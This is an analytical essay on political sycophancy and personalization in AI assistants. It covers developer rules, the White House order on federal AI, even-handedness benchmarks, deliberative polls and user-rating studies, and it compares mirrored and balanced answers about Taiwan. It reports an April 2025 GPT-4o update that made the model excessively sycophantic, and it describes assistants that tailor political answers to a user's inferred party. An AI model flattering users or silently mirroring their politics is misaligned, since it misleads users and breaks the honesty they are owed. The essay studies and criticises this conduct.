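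According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic also told Claude to describe a view well enough that its holders would recognize it as their own, a standard known as the "Ideological Turing Test". This would guard against the caricatures that models often produce when they speak for a group. The company also trained Claude not to push users to "challenge their perspectives", while OpenAI wants an assistant that is willing to challenge a user's thinking. Both companies want balance, but they may disagree about whether an assistant should raise opposing views unprompted or wait for the user to ask. Either assistant could give the Pennsylvania Democrat both sides of the Taiwan question, but OpenAI's might be more likely to ask, "have you considered deterrence?"

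President Trump's order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies must look for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", though AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order allows exceptions for national security systems. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the president as saying the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. But the government is a very large customer, and Government Executive (2025) expected the policy to affect the whole industry.

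The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 that developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This exception clearly allows a federal employee to ask for a conservative critique of a policy. It is less clear whether it allows an assistant to infer an employee's party from old messages and tilt its answers to match. The employee didn't ask for the tilt and probably can't see it, which suggests that the exception doesn't cover it. However, a developer could argue that it never built in any partisan judgment and that the model learned to please people.

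| Rules | Where the assistant may adapt | Where it may not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tone and style from context; a viewpoint on explicit request; a slant set by an outside developer | Facts or stance shifting to suit the user's opinion, phrasing or history |
| Anthropic | The strongest case for a view on request; defaults changed by a business | Volunteering political opinions or using persuasive rhetoric by default |
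| White House | Partisan judgments that the user prompts or can readily see | Other partisan judgments that the developer intentionally builds in |

The government's idea of neutrality is disputed. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "destructive" ideologies in AI, so its supporters are unlikely to consider the government impartial. The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal-leaning legal institute, objected that companies would have to fit an agency's own definition of neutrality and predicted that this would lead to censorship. Stray's approach avoids part of this problem because it would give both sides an equal say in whether an answer is fair.

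Rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. The study *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behavior. It mentions an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic, against OpenAI's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as their documents describe.

### How the companies measure even-handedness

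Anthropic tests models with pairs of requests that ask for the same task from opposite political sides. For example, one request might ask for an essay in favor of defending Taiwan and the other for an essay against it. Another model judges whether the two replies are equally helpful and thorough. Fortune reported these scores in November 2025, and the developers have since replaced all of the models scored.

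| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, so the model graded itself and its competitors. As a check, the company had GPT-5 judge a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one sounded neutral but didn't do what the user asked. The scores therefore depend partly on whether the judge counts politely dodging one side's request as unequal treatment. It surely should, since a user who wants an essay and gets a vague summary has received less help than a user on the other side who gets the essay.

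This test is seriously limited as a measure of mirroring, because an assistant that agreed with everybody could get a perfect score by helping both sides equally. It could write the Pennsylvania Democrat a good essay against defending Taiwan and her Republican neighbor an equally good one in favor. Anthropic also scored whether replies acknowledged opposing arguments, which would catch some of this mirroring.

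OpenAI's test comes closer. **OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views**, a press report on the test, says it measures whether the model presents political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers only one side. A model that grew angrier along with an angry user would score badly. The report criticizes OpenAI for never defining "bias" and argues that the test is more about the model's manner than about truth. That is a fair objection to calling the result "objectivity", but a weaker one to using the test to check for sycophancy, since that check should cover manner and one-sidedness.

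Neither company seems to have published a test for identity sycophancy, although Fu and colleagues have shown that researchers can run one.

### What people say they want

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave. Over one weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals online. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how opinion changed. These are some results for the 393 Americans.

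| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Draw perspectives from the user's national organizations, unless they conflict with human rights or marginalize some groups | 51% | 62% |
| Draw on those organizations whatever their human rights record | 35% | 39% |
| Draw on international organizations, even if this conflicts with local or national views | 52% | 55% |
| Draw on the country where the chatbot was made | 45% | 58% |
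| Give standardized answers that use no personal data | 59% | 65% |
| Use online activity to personalize, with the user's permission | 68% | 71% |
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 44% | 34% |

Most participants wanted chatbots to take some account of where a user lives, but the human rights condition mattered more to them than whether an organization was local, national or international. Still, drawing on "national organizations" is quite different from repeating what most people in a user's party think. Someone could want an assistant to use American sources on Taiwan but strongly object to hearing only what Democrats say.

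People rated each proposal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. By the end, majorities of Americans supported drawing on national organizations and also on international organizations that disagree with the national ones. Support for standardized answers and support for personalization with permission add up to 135%, so at least 35% of people must have supported both. An assistant could do both by giving the standard answer by default and offering personalization as an option. The results show little about what people would choose when an assistant can't do both.

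The rise in support for standardized answers is also weaker than it looks. The average rating rose by only 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. The share who answered "don't know" fell from 15% to 7% while opposition barely moved, so the weekend seems mainly to have helped undecided people form a view. The shift in opinion about assistants using past conversations is more convincing. Opposition to using them without telling the user rose from 36% to 52%, while support for using them when users know about it and can delete their history rose to 78%.

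In all four countries, only a minority thought a chatbot designed as an assistant should be able to respond in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive. Support was highest in Spain, at 41%. This poses a problem for balanced answers, because an assistant can't give the strongest case for every serious position on abortion or immigration without offending somebody. Respondents may have been thinking of insults rather than arguments, but the question covered both. OpenAI, by contrast, treats avoiding a subject because it is controversial as a kind of agenda.

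The participants may not be typical either. About a third of the Americans in the first survey were interested in participating, and 41% of those invited took part. Researchers weighted the results to match the population by age, gender and education, but this can't correct for an unusual interest in chatbots.

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford ran another forum, on personalized AI agents, with nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025)). A November 2025 forum with several other companies included 503 people from India and the United States. Participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardized ones, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). They wanted the tailoring to be based on what users tell the agent,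 not on guesses from their location or language. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* likewise reports a preference for agents that ask users about norms rather than assume them.

In 2023, 65% of Americans supported standardized answers, while participants in the 2025 forum preferred tailoring, but the two questions differed. The 2023 proposal defined "standardized" as using no personal data, whereas the 2025 forum asked about culture. Local customs also matter more when an agent books a dinner or writes to a client than when a chatbot explains a policy. In both forums, people were more favorable to personalization when the user controls it. An assistant that infers the Pennsylvania Democrat's party and adjusts its answer about Taiwan without saying so doesn't give the user that control.

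OpenAI has also compared the public's judgments with its own rules. It had people rank possible replies and had a model rank the same replies according to the *Model Spec*. The rankings largely agreed, which is mildly encouraging, although the company notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

### What people reward

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Members of both parties thought most of the models leaned left. Hall writes in Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that Democrats in the study liked left-leaning answers more than Republicans did, and Republicans liked right-leaning ones more, but both liked neutral answers the most.

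That seems to contradict the experiments of Cheng, Rathje and their colleagues, in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them. The results differ partly because those participants mostly compared agreement with criticism or disagreement, while Westwood and colleagues also offered neutral answers. Someone might like neutral answers best and still prefer flattery to hostility. Reading a single answer also differs from having a conversation, where agreement can feel like being understood.

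Cheng's and Rathje's results support a more troubling possibility, that people can't reliably tell agreement from neutrality. The Pennsylvania Democrat may sincerely want a neutral assistant and still give a mirrored answer five stars for neutrality, because an answer that matches her views seems neutral to her. Her rating then leads the developer to produce more answers like it. Stray's test is designed to address this problem by having people who disagree with her rate the same answer.

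In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 Americans in 2025 whether they would want a chatbot to tailor its answers to 60 everyday questions. On average, they wanted tailoring for 48% of subjective questions and 34% of objective ones. It was more popular for advice (49%) than for information (35%). In a second study, 800 people put a set of questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and sent back the answers. Although users said they valued privacy, an extra 40 cents made participants twice as likely to share what their chatbot had remembered about them.

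The chatbots generally seemed to personalize more than people in the survey wanted. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues measured personalization by counting how many of a user's five recommendations fell outside the five most common ones. That count alone doesn't separate tailoring from the ordinary randomness of a chatbot's replies. People did want tailored food recommendations, but the chatbots suggested Italian and Mexican to nearly everyone. These findings don't directly concern political opinions, but they suggest that developers can't learn what users want from a chatbot just by watching what users accept.

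OpenAI relied too much on users' immediate reactions in its GPT-4o update. It withdrew the update within days of complaints and said it would depend less on short-term feedback. In Free Systems, Hall concludes from this that assistants shouldn't guess a user's politics. He built a prototype that first gives a neutral answer, then offers a menu of labeled perspectives, such as libertarian. This is Sorensen's steerable design, with the user visibly choosing the perspective.

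The menu would end hidden mirroring but not one-sided reading. A user who always picks her own party's perspective would get much the same answers as before, though she would know they mirrored her party. Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta, admits that users might rarely open the menu and that a company's version of a political outlook could become a caricature. He suggests having political groups write or approve the perspectives. He also proposes showing two side by side, which would expose people to more disagreement but make every answer longer and require someone to choose the pair.

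Researchers could learn more by having users rate a mirrored and a balanced answer twice, once immediately and once after seeing the arguments that each one left out. If the mirrored answer lost support in the second rating, developers would have a reason to train on that rating.

### Three answers about Taiwan

Suppose the Pennsylvania Democrat mentions her party and state, and asks whether the United States should defend Taiwan. A mirrored answer might be:

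> Probably not. A war with China could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side, and it could turn nuclear. It would also do enormous damage to the world economy. The United States can support Taiwan through diplomacy and trade without sending its own forces into a fight thousands of miles away.

A balanced answer might be:

> No treaty obliges the United States to fight for Taiwan, though American law provides for supplying it with defensive weapons. China claims the island, but the People's Republic has never governed it. The main case for defending Taiwan is that it is a peaceful democracy and that firm American support may deter an attack. The main case against is that a war could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side, cost the world trillions of dollars and turn nuclear. A firm promise to fight might also provoke China. Some people would send weapons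 but no troops. Experts disagree about what the United States should do. Your answer may depend on whether you think a promise to fight would prevent a war, and on what you would be willing to risk if it didn't.

An assistant could keep that answer exactly as it is and add her group's opinion as information:

In June 2025, 30% of the Democrats in a sample of Pennsylvania voters favored giving Taiwan military support if China invaded. After a weekend of briefings and discussion, 69% did. The sample was small, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a national poll a month later, most Democrats favored sending arms but split almost evenly on using the Navy to break a Chinese blockade.

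| Answer | What she learns | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | The dangers of a war, and a conclusion | The case for deterrence, the option of sending only arms, and the fact that her party shaped the answer |
| Balanced | Basic facts, the main arguments on both sides, and what the choice depends on | What other people think, and most of the history of the dispute |
| Balanced, with group opinion | All of that, plus how Democrats answered and how some changed their minds | What Republicans think, and which arguments changed people's minds |

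Every factual statement in the mirrored answer is defensible, so a fact-checker would probably pass it and might even call it objective. Someone who wants to defend Taiwan would notice at once that it leaves out deterrence. That person might also criticize the balanced answer, perhaps for including too little about why Taiwan's democracy matters to other countries.

Adding the poll results has risks of its own. The 30% figure alone could nudge her toward opposing military support, and the 69% figure alone could nudge her toward favoring it by suggesting that informed Democrats have settled the matter. Giving both, with the date and the wording, makes either nudge less likely. The assistant should put the figures after the arguments, so that she can think about the question before learning where her party stands. If she didn't ask what other Democrats think, it could offer the figures and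 let her decide whether to see them.
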